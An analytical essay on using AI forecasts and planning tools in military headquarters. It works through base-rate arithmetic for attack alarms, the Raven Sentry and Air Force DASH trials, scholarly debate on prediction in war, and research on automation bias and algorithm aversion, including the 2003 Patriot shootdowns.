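Most alarms from a seemingly accurate system can be false, even against an enemy who never adapts. In another invented example, a headquarters watches ten sectors for 100 days, and attacks occur on 20 of those 1,000 sector-days. The software raises an alarm before 90 percent of the attacks and on 10 percent of the quiet sector-days, which produces 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones.

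| | Attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No alarm | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Attacks follow only 18 of the 116 alarms, or about 16 percent. It is easy to read the 90 percent as the chance that an alarm is right, but it is the share of attacks that trigger an alarm. An officer looking at an alarm needs the share of alarms that attacks follow, which also depends on the *base rate*, the frequency of attacks in general. Bayes' theorem combines the two:

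P(attack | alarm) = (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

The alarm is still informative. It raises the estimated chance of an attack from 2 percent to 16 percent, and its absence lowers the estimate to about 0.2 percent, so the headquarters could reasonably borrow troops from a sector with no alarm.

Catching the last two attacks would hardly help, because only 20 of 118 alarms, or 17 percent, would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10 percent to 2 percent instead would raise that share to 48 percent. The share also rises when attacks are more frequent. If they came on 100 of the 1,000 sector-days, half of the original software's alarms would be correct. A good record in a busy sector therefore may not carry over to a quiet one.

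Overall accuracy is a particularly poor guide. The software is correct on 900 of the 1,000 sector-days, or 90 percent. A program that never raised an alarm would be 98 percent accurate but miss every attack.

### When an alarm justifies acting

Whether a 16 percent chance is enough to act on depends on which action the headquarters would take. The colonel's earlier rule was to act when the probability of an attack exceeds *C*/*L*. If the attack comes, acting averts the loss *L*, but the headquarters still loses *C* by acting, so the net benefit *B* is *L* − *C*. The threshold can therefore be written as *C*/(*B* + *C*), where *C* is also what the headquarters loses if it acts and no attack comes.

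With *C* at 1 and *B* at 4, the threshold is 20 percent, so this alarm alone does not justify moving the reserve. Based on the counts in the table, moving on every alarm would gain 4 on 18 occasions and lose 1 on 98, for a net loss of 26.

Moving the reserve is only one possible response. Waking its drivers and starting the engines might have a cost of 0.1 and a benefit of 2 if an attack came, which puts the threshold just under 5 percent. The same alarm therefore justifies waking the drivers but not moving the reserve. If the proposed response is to shell the wood, *C* has to include the lives of anyone in it, and the threshold may be very high.

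The colonel can also look for a second sign. The odds of an attack are 18 to 98, and she needs odds of 1 to 4. A patrol's report of engine noise would be enough if such reports were about 1.4 times as common before attacks as on quiet days. This assumes the report is independent of the alarm. If the patrol only went out because of the alarm and heard what it expected, its report adds much less.

The example also shows how a response can distort the software's record. If the headquarters moves a reserve on every alarm and this deters half of the 18 attacks, only 9 attacks will follow the 116 alarms. The software's measured accuracy will fall from 16 percent to 8, although the forecasts are as good as before and the response is working. If engineers then retrain the software on this record, it will learn to give real warning signs too little weight.

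A headquarters could score forecasts that the software made before anyone started acting on them, or forecasts for sectors where no reserve was available. Medical researchers would deal with a similar problem by withholding treatment from a randomly chosen group, but few commanders would agree to withhold warnings from randomly chosen soldiers.

### Raven Sentry

US intelligence officers in Afghanistan built a system called Raven Sentry to forecast insurgent attacks. The primary account of it is a 2024 article in the Army War College journal *Parameters* by Thomas Spahr, an Army colonel who had served on the intelligence staff in Afghanistan. The team used records of past attacks and unclassified sources such as weather data, news reports and commercial satellite images. Spahr reports that the system was about 70 percent accurate by October 2020. It went out of use when US forces left in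 August 2021.

That percentage is useful only if the reader knows what it measures. If it is the share of attacks that were preceded by a warning, then at the base rate and false-alarm rate in the example above, an alarm would be right only about 12 percent of the time. If it is the share of warnings that were followed by an attack, an alarm would be right 70 percent of the time and would easily justify moving a reserve. Attacks were also much more frequent in Afghanistan in 2020 than in the example, which would make an alarm more likely to be right.

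Afghanistan was a favourable place to try this because the US had been fighting the same insurgents there for almost two decades. An army facing a new opponent would have no comparable record. Guards who received a warning could also have deterred an attack, so a false alarm is hard to tell from a successful defence. *Cognitive Warfare and Organizational Design* (Silver, Sick and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites only Spahr's article for its claim that AI tools allow "proactive rather than reactive planning". Spahr's article is reasonable evidence that such warnings are possible, but it doesn't show how well they would work elsewhere.

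### The Air Force's planning trials

More detailed figures exist for a different task, drafting plans. In 2025 the US Air Force held three trials called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which software companies competed with military staff. The Air Force claimed that in the first trial AI made planning seven times faster without increasing mistakes.

In the second trial, people and software wrote detailed plans to strike a given set of targets with a given set of aircraft and weapons. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of the software's plans would not have worked. It would take an expert to notice the errors, such as choosing the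 wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

The U.S. Air Force's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". This is compatible with Claude's description if many of the human plans were also flawed. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute checking each option would need five hours for a single problem, much longer than the hour the software took for all of them. The companies had only two weeks to write the software, and the Air Force reports that one change to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

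Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that, in the third trial, the best software produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97 percent of them were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard. The problems included planning an air strike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy ship.

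The experiment compared the best of several AI tools with the typical performance of people working in difficult conditions. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, explains that the organisers deliberately put the participants under stress and outside their normal training. Most of them knew air operations, but the problems also involved the sea, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Because the real networks are classified, everyone worked with unclassified approximations of the data the participants normally use.

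People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company with the 97 percent result had standardised all the data beforehand, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. That is legitimate engineering, but a headquarters whose reports arrive late, incomplete and in different formats would have to do this during the battle.

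Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps in his team's model for producing an executable plan. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Another two-week DASH, which Henley (2026) reported in September, partly tested a faster way to acquire software.

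These trials make it plausible that software can draft workable plans faster than a tired staff, but they are much weaker evidence about forecasting. The scores record whether a plan was viable and tactically valid, not whether it would succeed against an enemy who reacted to it. Even the weather was not fully included in the simulation, so people added effects such as airfield closures by hand.

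Faster planning could reduce the need for forecasts. A colonel who can get a usable plan in one minute instead of 19 can spend the other 18 waiting for another report before she commits.

### Baseball and an enemy who changes the rules

Silver and his three co-authors, serving officers from the Navy, Air Force, Army and Marine Corps, make a broad case in *Joint Force Quarterly* for US forces to move from intuition to data-led, AI-enabled decisions. They begin with a similar move by the Oakland Athletics, a baseball team that had less than a third of the New York Yankees' payroll in 2002. The team chose players using statistics that its rivals undervalued and tied the Yankees for the most wins in the league.

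Most of their argument is about organisation. They think staffs already have useful tools but treat them like search engines, asking one question and giving up when the answer disappoints. They recommend training people to refine the software's answers, moving decisions to lower levels where possible, and matching the amount of automation to the task. Predictable work, such as assessing which units are ready to fight, could be largely automated. People and software would model the enemy together. When the staff compares courses of action, the software could have a weighted vote. Software could also monitor far more reports than a staff can and flag any change above a threshold people set.

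Silver and colleagues cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) to show the value of training. In it, AI raised the performance of below-average workers by 43 percent and of above-average ones by 17 percent. Those workers were management consultants doing business tasks, and nobody was trying to deceive them. Silver and colleagues leave trust in the tools and the tools' vulnerability to an enemy for future research. That is a fair limit for an article about organisation, but whether a commander should act on a forecast depends heavily on both. They warn planners to resist overreliance, yet conclude that human judgment "must not become a brake on progress". In the example with 98 false alarms, an officer who declined to act on the forecasts would have been right most of the time.

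Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, thinks that war is a poor setting for this kind of prediction. Machine learning finds regularities in past data, and its predictions get worse where data is scarce, biased or deliberately corrupted. Nuclear war is the extreme case, with so little data that a model would have to learn from simulations based on their designers' assumptions about how an opponent would behave. Johnson also draws on the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who wrote that war is directed at something that reacts. An opponent rarely follows the same rules and often tries to change them.

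Much of Johnson's case rests on Boyd's idea of orientation. Boyd used the term for how people interpret what they see, drawing on their traditions, experience and habits of mind as well as the latest reports. In his account, orientation influences every other part of the loop. Johnson argues that software trained on a fixed set of data lacks this wider understanding, so a person has to notice when circumstances have changed and decide how to reconfigure the software. He expects much of this work to fall on junior leaders, who would have to judge the reliability of predictions while fighting. Under such pressure, they might defer to the software too readily.

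These points seem to weaken the baseball comparison. A baseball team plays 162 games in a regular season under fixed rules, and everyone can see who won. Silver and colleagues point out that the Boston Red Sox had adopted Oakland's approach by 2004, so even in baseball a successful method doesn't stay exclusive for long. In war, the other side can copy the method, feed it false data or stop doing whatever it predicts.

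Johnson's argument also has a gap, because a war too unpredictable for software is also very hard for people to predict. He concedes that human decisions in war are far from perfect, but he often compares software with the Clausewitzian "genius" of a great commander, which most staffs lack. The people in the third DASH trial produced viable plans less than half the time, although the conditions were designed to be hard for them. To settle the matter, someone would have to give staff officers and software the same reports, record both sets of forecasts in advance and compare them with what happened.

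The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Johnson accepts that AI can speed up standard tasks such as logistics, satellite navigation and collating open sources, though he thinks even routine orders become risky in fast-moving combat. Silver and colleagues would keep people involved in modelling the enemy. They disagree most about whether an armed force should reorganise around AI tools before anyone has shown that the tools can forecast what an opponent who knows about them will do.

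### What a good record can and cannot show

C. Anthony Pfaff, a philosopher and retired Army colonel at the Army War College, shares many of Johnson's doubts but expects AI to help with interpretation as well as routine work. In the monograph that expands on his article, Pfaff imagines software that flags a group of enemy armoured vehicles spread too widely for a defence and too irregularly for an attack. The soldiers suggest that the formation may be a feint or protecting something valuable, such as an air-defence unit. They have the software search for radio signals and supply traffic that would fit one explanation or the other.

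This is *abduction*, reasoning from a surprising observation to the most plausible explanation. Johnson treats it as something only people do, whereas Pfaff thinks supporting it is one of the most valuable things AI can do for a headquarters. The headquarters then has to decide when an explanation is good enough to act on.

Pfaff argues that the common indicators of software's reliability help least when its output is a plan, a prediction or an assessment of what the enemy intends, because nobody can check that output before acting. The usual advice is to rely on software that has proved reliable, and he describes four common indicators: checks that the model is correct, its robustness in varied conditions, its record of successes and failures, and expert judgment. These work reasonably well for software that identifies tanks in photographs, because a person can look at the photograph and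 engineers can retrain the model if it was wrong.

Even the outcome may not show whether the judgment was sound, because the best available plan can fail and a plan can succeed for reasons unrelated to the thinking behind it. Pfaff's historical example is Ulysses S. Grant's 1863 Vicksburg campaign, in which Grant left his supply lines behind and moved between two enemy forces. The city fell, but Pfaff allows that the decision may have been a gamble under political pressure. He also cites a well-known image classifier that seemed able to distinguish huskies from wolves. Its record was good, but when somebody examined how it worked, they found that it had learned to detect snow in the background.

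Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A *puzzle* has a right answer, and more data usually helps to find it. A *mystery*, such as what an enemy commander will decide tomorrow, may have no answer that anyone can confirm in time. More data may not help and can even widen the range of reasonable estimates. Identifying the trucks in the wood as bridging trucks solves a puzzle, but whether the enemy will use them before dawn remains a mystery.

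His argument is strongest for decisions that happen once, and weaker for forecasts that a headquarters makes every day. The outcome of one forecast of a 60 percent chance shows little about whether the forecast was good. A hundred such forecasts can be tested, and they are *calibrated* if the event happens about 60 times. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a forecaster who gave every sector-day in the earlier example a 2 percent chance would be perfectly calibrated but useless. If the forecaster's record also shows an ability to separate dangerous days from quiet ones, it is good evidence of skill. That evidence holds only while the enemy behaves roughly as he did when the record was made, and an enemy who finds out about the system has a reason to change his behavior.

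In place of reliability alone, Pfaff would judge how well the whole arrangement of people, software and procedures fits the situation it has to deal with. He divides this *fit* into three parts:

- *Representational fit* is how well the arrangement shows what is happening. Its measures include whether the picture has the right amount of detail, whether it makes uncertainty visible and how well the software detects anomalies.
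- *Inferential fit* is the quality of the explanations. The staff lists competing explanations, including the possibility that nothing unusual is going on, and scores how well each accounts for the evidence. It also checks each one for internal consistency and for conflicts with what it knows about the wider operation.
- *Adaptive fit* is how well the arrangement supports good decisions and learns from their results, including whether it helps people to reconsider their goals.

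Pfaff suggests judging anomaly detection by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of real events that trigger an alarm. The software in the earlier example would score about 0.26, a much more useful warning than its overall accuracy of 90 percent. He would also compare each explanation with the commander's action threshold, the level of confidence at which she is prepared to act. The calculation with *B* and *C* is one way to set that threshold. Pfaff acknowledges that the threshold will be partly subjective because it depends on how much risk she will accept.

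At the river, the staff would therefore note the 60 percent chance of a crossing and also ask what else could explain the trucks, such as a deception or an ordinary supply stop, and what signs would show which explanation was right. It would repeat the scoring as reports arrived and check whether the scores were getting worse. A steady decline would suggest that the brigade's understanding of the enemy was out of date, perhaps before a failed forecast made this obvious.

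Pfaff's scheme is a proposal, and he reports no trial showing that units using these measures make better decisions. He admits that a decision can be fully assessed only after it has been carried out, so his measures would supplement outcomes as a test. The fit he aims for only has to be better than the enemy's.

The greater difficulty is with what Pfaff calls *cognitive resonance*, a term he takes from Attila Márton Putnoki and Tamás Orosz, who define it as how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's changing preferences and expectations. Some agreement is useful, since a commander cannot use advice she finds unintelligible. But Pfaff himself warns that trusting output because it agrees with experience can reinforce existing biases. If software predicted a northern crossing because the colonel expected one, it would score well for resonance even if the crossing came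 in the south. A separate measure of how often the software's forecasts differed from the staff's and proved right would help to catch this problem.

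## Over-reliance on machine advice

Software output that matches a commander's view can reinforce her mistakes, the danger in Pfaff's cognitive resonance. She or her staff may also give up a correct view when the software contradicts it. In the river example, suppose the intelligence officer decides from the drone film that the trucks are carrying ordinary supplies, and makes a note of it. The software then labels them as bridging trucks, and he deletes the note.

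He may have corrected a mistake. But if the label was wrong and the film showed it, he showed *automation bias*, the tendency to follow machine advice instead of checking for oneself, even when the advice is wrong.

### Automation bias, complacency and lost skill

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. In an *error of commission*, a person acts on wrong advice, as the intelligence officer did. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. The officer would make this error if he ignored a patrol's report of boats in the south because the map showed nothing there.

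*Complacency* means that an officer has stopped monitoring the machine, for example by never opening the film to check its labels because the last fifty were right. *The Development of Overtrust* simulates this with a robot that feeds a cat. Participants imagined that they were on holiday and could phone home to check on the feeding, but calling meant missing something more entertaining, such as a jungle trip. The robot failed after several successful feedings, and the researchers counted anyone who skipped the call as overtrusting it. This measure is strict, because skipping a check on a machine that has always worked can be a sensible decision even if the machine then fails.

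An officer who has *lost the skill* still opens the film but, after a year of reading the AI's labels, can no longer recognise a bridging truck. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes a related problem, in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the experimenters took it away. They seem to have learned the AI's wrong rule, because their errors persisted despite practice and spread to ambiguous cases. Switching off faulty software may therefore not immediately restore its users' own judgment.

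Trust is *justified* when it matches how reliable the advice is. If the officer has compared several hundred labels with what patrols later found, and the labels were usually right, he has good grounds for accepting most new ones unchecked.

### When a human check lowers accuracy

Suppose that software classifies 1,000 vehicles as military or civilian and gets 900 right. An officer reviews every answer, accepting 95 percent of the correct ones and overriding 25 percent of the wrong ones. Because there are only two options, overriding a wrong answer produces the right one, so she corrects 25 of the software's 100 errors. But she also rejects 45 correct answers. Together they get 880 right, 20 fewer than the software alone.

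If *m* is the machine's accuracy, *a* the share of its correct advice that the person accepts and *r* the share of its wrong advice that she overrides, then:

team accuracy = *ma* + (1 − *m*)*r* = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.88

Suppose software is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and an officer who reviews its advice corrects 25 of its 100 errors. If she accepts 95 percent of its correct answers, she follows the software in 930 cases and the team is right 88 percent of the time. If she accepts 98 percent, she rejects only 18 correct answers. She then follows the software in 957 cases, and the team is right 90.7 percent of the time. Over-reliance therefore means following advice when it is wrong, and an officer who nearly always agrees with good software may be using it well.

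A human check helps only if it separates good advice from bad. When there are two options, the officer improves on the machine's advice only if more than half of her overrides are right. In the worse case above, 25 of her 70 overrides were right, and in the better case, 25 of 43 were. A headquarters could keep this count for any task where the correct answer later becomes known.

As software becomes more accurate, an officer who overrides it must make fewer mistakes to improve on its results. If the officer catches a quarter of the software's errors, wrongly rejecting one correct answer in 36 cancels the benefit when the software is 90 percent accurate. At 99 percent accuracy, wrongly rejecting about one in 400 is enough to cancel it. Good software may also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias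 errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but they seldom are. If mistaking a bus for a troop carrier is much worse than the reverse, an officer who overrides the machine only to change its answer to "civilian" could lower the team's accuracy and still save lives. When there are more than two options, such as four possible crossing points, an officer who rightly rejects the machine's choice must still find the correct one among the other three.

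### Random advice on whether to kill

How often people follow wrong advice depends heavily on the task. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the highest rates, from a simulated drone war with civilian participants. Each participant saw eight greyscale images of possible targets for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each target as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, the participant answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

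The researchers programmed the robot to disagree at random in half of the 12 trials, so its advice was worthless. In the first experiment, 135 people from a university sample reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of the cases in which the robot disagreed. Their accuracy, initially 72.1 percent, fell to 53.8 percent in those cases. In the second, 423 people recruited online reversed in 67.3 percent of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

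When the robot's random advice happened to agree with them, people who kept their answer became about 16 percentage points more confident in it. In a headquarters, that could be as harmful as a reversal, because a confident officer has less reason to send the second drone.

Participants had some sense of when they were wrong. They changed their answers more readily if the first answer had been mistaken or if they had felt unsure of it. They were more reluctant to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian". How human the robot looked made little difference. Even when the adviser was a plain machine that answered in a text box, participants changed their answers in 65.1 percent of disagreements.

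Disagreeing in six of 12 trials would hardly have exposed the robot, although Holbrook and his colleagues think people might have noticed that something was wrong with a partner who disagreed that often. Two independent judges who are each right 72 percent of the time would disagree in about five trials out of 12. Nobody told the participants whether their answers were right, and those in the second experiment rated the robot as more capable than themselves. They were following an adviser of unknown quality about something they could no longer see, which makes deferring a more understandable mistake than ignoring evidence on the screen.

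### Reasoning puzzles and time pressure

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, using problems that people could check for themselves. The problems came from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but a few seconds of arithmetic shows that it costs five.

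Shaw and Nave use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of both intuition and deliberate thought. In their study, the performance gap between people with an accurate AI and people with a faulty one had a Cohen's *h* of 0.81, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions. A gap of that size could be, for example, 70 percent correct in one group and 30 percent in the other. Using the AI also raised people's confidence, even after errors.

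Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents Shaw and Nave's experiments as a matter for managers, but one is closely relevant to a military headquarters. In it, time pressure reduced participants' performance. An accurate AI offset some of that loss, whereas a faulty AI lowered accuracy with or without time pressure. The pattern remained in the third experiment, in which they paid participants for each item and gave them feedback.

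People in Shaw and Nave's study followed faulty advice even when they had time, so the result does not show that time pressure makes people surrender to the AI. It suggests that good advice helps most when time is short, which is also when a commander will be most tempted to buy the software. People surrendered more if they trusted AI more, scored lower on fluid intelligence, or enjoyed effortful thinking less. A staff that had worked all night might resemble them, but Shaw and Nave did not test tired officers or use puzzles that involved an enemy.

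### Aircraft, civilians and cadets

Two related studies tested people on the military task of identifying aircraft. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI then offered an identification, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answers.

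Participants switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Their background in AI was measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate of switching rose from 20 percent for people with the least background to 25 percent for those with somewhat more, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners who know a little overestimate how much they understand.

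The curve shows who changes their answer, which is an imperfect measure of over-reliance because a switch from wrong to right counts the same as one from right to wrong. The low switching rate among the most knowledgeable participants could reflect good judgment, as Horowitz and Kahn believe, or a general reluctance to change answers. The participants were also members of the public, whom Horowitz and Kahn considered a fair stand-in because the task needed no military expertise.

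Kahn and colleagues tested that assumption by giving the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets were future Army officers with military training but little or no experience of command. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets followed the AI's wrong advice an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores and background in AI.

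Cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's stated reliability than civilians did. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when they read that it had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 percent when they read that testing was still under way. Civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases. Fewer cadets than civilians believed that AI is more accurate than people, but more found it exciting.

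The result is encouraging, but the cadets differed from the civilians in many ways besides their training. They had volunteered for a military career, earned a small course credit for taking part, and scored 77 percent in practice, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. They also took the survey three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar. Statistical adjustment can account only for differences the researchers measured. The task gave each cadet one aircraft and one adviser, so it provides little evidence about how a major would act after 20 hours awake, when colleagues have all accepted the same forecast.

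### The Patriot losses of 2003

The best-documented military case comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On the night of 22–23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait while a US Army Patriot missile battery watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The battery's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the battery's crew saw a symbol for one coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. When they received no answer, they fired, killing both airmen.

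The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, lists eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria were very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for one of the two identification signals that coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's equipment for answering the other signal had a fault, probably in its power supply, which did not show in the cockpit.

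The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused their training on recognising false alarms.

Investigators at US Central Command put more weight on the aircraft's failed transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports their conclusion that the crew that shot it down had acted within existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board took a compatible view of the crew's conduct but counted the rules themselves among the causes.

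On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, in his F/A-18. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook his jet for an Iraqi missile, and their matching reports made them more confident, so the error came as much from the group as from individuals.

Patriot did well at its main job. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and that none caused any damage. The operating protocol was largely automatic because its designers expected heavy missile attacks, in which a slow crew could lose its battery. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over 30 days.

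This was another example of the base-rate problem. The US batteries engaged only 11 targets, and two of them (18 percent) were aircraft from their own side. The batteries sound very reliable when those two shootdowns are compared with all 41,000 sorties, a rate of about one in 20,000.

John Hawley, a researcher at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootings at the request of the general in charge of Army air defence training, who was troubled by the crews' "absolute trust in automation". In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) concludes that the conditions for automation bias existed before the shootings. Operational tests had shown years earlier that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the developers did not fully fix the problem and training did not cover it. Crews practised routines until they could perform them quickly, and commanders often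 gave key posts to inexperienced people.

Hawley therefore warns against placing too much blame on the operators, who did what the Army had taught them. When an organisation's procedures require people to trust a machine more than is warranted, Kahn and colleagues attribute the resulting errors to senior decisions rather than individual bias. This applies to much of the Tornado case. The operators had no film to examine and no contrary report, and the only check left to them was to wait while a missile seemed to be approaching.

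### Rejecting good advice

The officer in the earlier example who lost her team 45 correct answers made the opposite mistake, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*. People reject an algorithm's advice in favour of their own judgment even when they have evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people trusted a usually reliable system less after it failed. A staff that has experienced 98 false alarms may be slow to respond to a real one.

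Kahn and colleagues offer the USS *Vincennes* as a military case. In 1988 the cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected this. The Navy's investigation supports a narrower claim. The system's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while crew members reported that it was descending and might be a fighter. The data were more accurate than the crew's reports, but the system did not simply label the aircraft an airliner.

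The cadet experiment seems to show that aversion to AI advice is far more common than automation bias, but its figures for aversion are doubtful. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of the rounds they counted and civilians in 45.1 percent, while following wrong advice in only 3.9 and 9.0 percent. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and AI gave the advice in about 44 percent of these, or roughly 520. The paper counts 516 in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer, which would mean that it almost never agreed with anyone. More probably, the count includes rounds in which it did agree. If so, cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer were recorded as rejecting good advice. The comparison of wrong advice is much less affected, because people rarely abandon an answer that an adviser has just confirmed.

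Some resistance to machine advice depends on the kind of decision. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military moral dilemmas, several participants denied that a machine could understand right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." When they followed the robot's recommendation, they gave their own reasons, such as saving more lives. It is hard to know how far to believe these accounts, because someone swayed by advice may sincerely think they reached the conclusion alone. Still, it was reasonable of them to treat moral decisions differently, because a program's good record of recognising trucks is not a reason to trust its advice on which lives to risk.

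Aversion is also easier to overlook. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same. An officer who shells a farm on the software's advice will face an inquiry, but if he dismisses a correct warning and the enemy crosses the river, he can say the intelligence was uncertain.

### Training, displayed uncertainty and deciding first

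Armed forces most readily turn to more training as a remedy, and the West Point results give it some support. But the Patriot crews were trained too, and their training taught them partly to trust the system, so the content of training must matter more than the amount. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short introduction to AI could even increase reliance by moving complete beginners towards the peak, although nobody has tested this in a controlled experiment. In the cadet study, general background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers had controlled for other differences.

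Practice with the machine's actual failures seems more promising. According to Hawley, the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to train on confusing scenarios that included surprises. An instructor could do the same in a headquarters by inserting wrong labels into an exercise and recording who catches them. This would at least measure *a* and *r* for a real staff. Evidence that such practice carries over into combat is still lacking.

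Another approach is to show how uncertain the advice is. Suppose the 90 percent accurate software in the earlier example flags 20 of every 100 answers as doubtful, and these include 7 of its 10 errors. It is then right on 13 of the 20 doubtful answers and 77 of the other 80. If the officer accepts those 80 and judges the 20 herself with 75 percent accuracy, she gets 15 right and the team reaches 92 percent. This helps because the software is only 65 percent accurate on the doubtful answers, although it is more accurate than she is overall. If those cases are also hard for her and her accuracy on them is only 60 percent, the team falls to 89 percent, and she would do better to accept all of the software's answers.

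The example depends on flags that pick out the errors, which a general warning does not do. Holbrook's robot told participants that it could make mistakes, and most still reversed their answers when it disagreed. The cadets did respond to a description of how the adviser had been tested, but in that experiment the advice was right or wrong at random whichever description they were given. They were trusting the description, which is sensible only if someone honest and competent wrote it. In a 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, G. Romeo and D. Conti warn that explanations can also increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. They favour designs that make users verify the output independently.

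Asking people to decide before they see the advice is easy and leaves a record of what they thought, but it is clearly not enough on its own. Holbrook's participants all gave their own answers first, then abandoned them in about six in ten disagreements or more. His experiments cannot show whether they would have deferred even more if the advice had come first, because no group received it that way. *Cognitive forcing* is a family of techniques that includes making people think before they see a recommendation. Holbrook and colleagues mention a study by Zana Buçinca and others in which it did reduce over-reliance, though the task was planning healthy meals.

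The cadets and civilians in the aircraft studies also answered first, and in the easier rounds they kept their answers much more often. Those experiments differed from Holbrook's in several ways, most notably that participants could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's had only their memory of a briefly shown image. Forming an opinion first probably protects people best when they have something to check it against. The intelligence officer's software should therefore keep the film one click away from the label, and his superiors should give him time to watch it. Reports of very short approval times for strikes in Gaza are troubling for the same reason.

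If there is no time to check at the moment of decision, the check has to come earlier. After the Tornado inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its identification equipment with a control authority just after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that any failure would trigger a cockpit warning. The Patriot crew would still have had only a minute to decide, but the Tornado's crew would have known about the fault hours earlier and could have followed the procedures for returning without a working transponder.

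## Groupthink and errors that everyone shares

The Patriot operators who shot down Lieutenant White's jet grew more confident because their reports matched. A commander can grow more confident in the same way when the staff agrees. Suppose nine officers advise the colonel at the river on whether the enemy will cross in the north or the south, and all nine say north. Their agreement may be overwhelming evidence or hardly any, depending on how they reached it.

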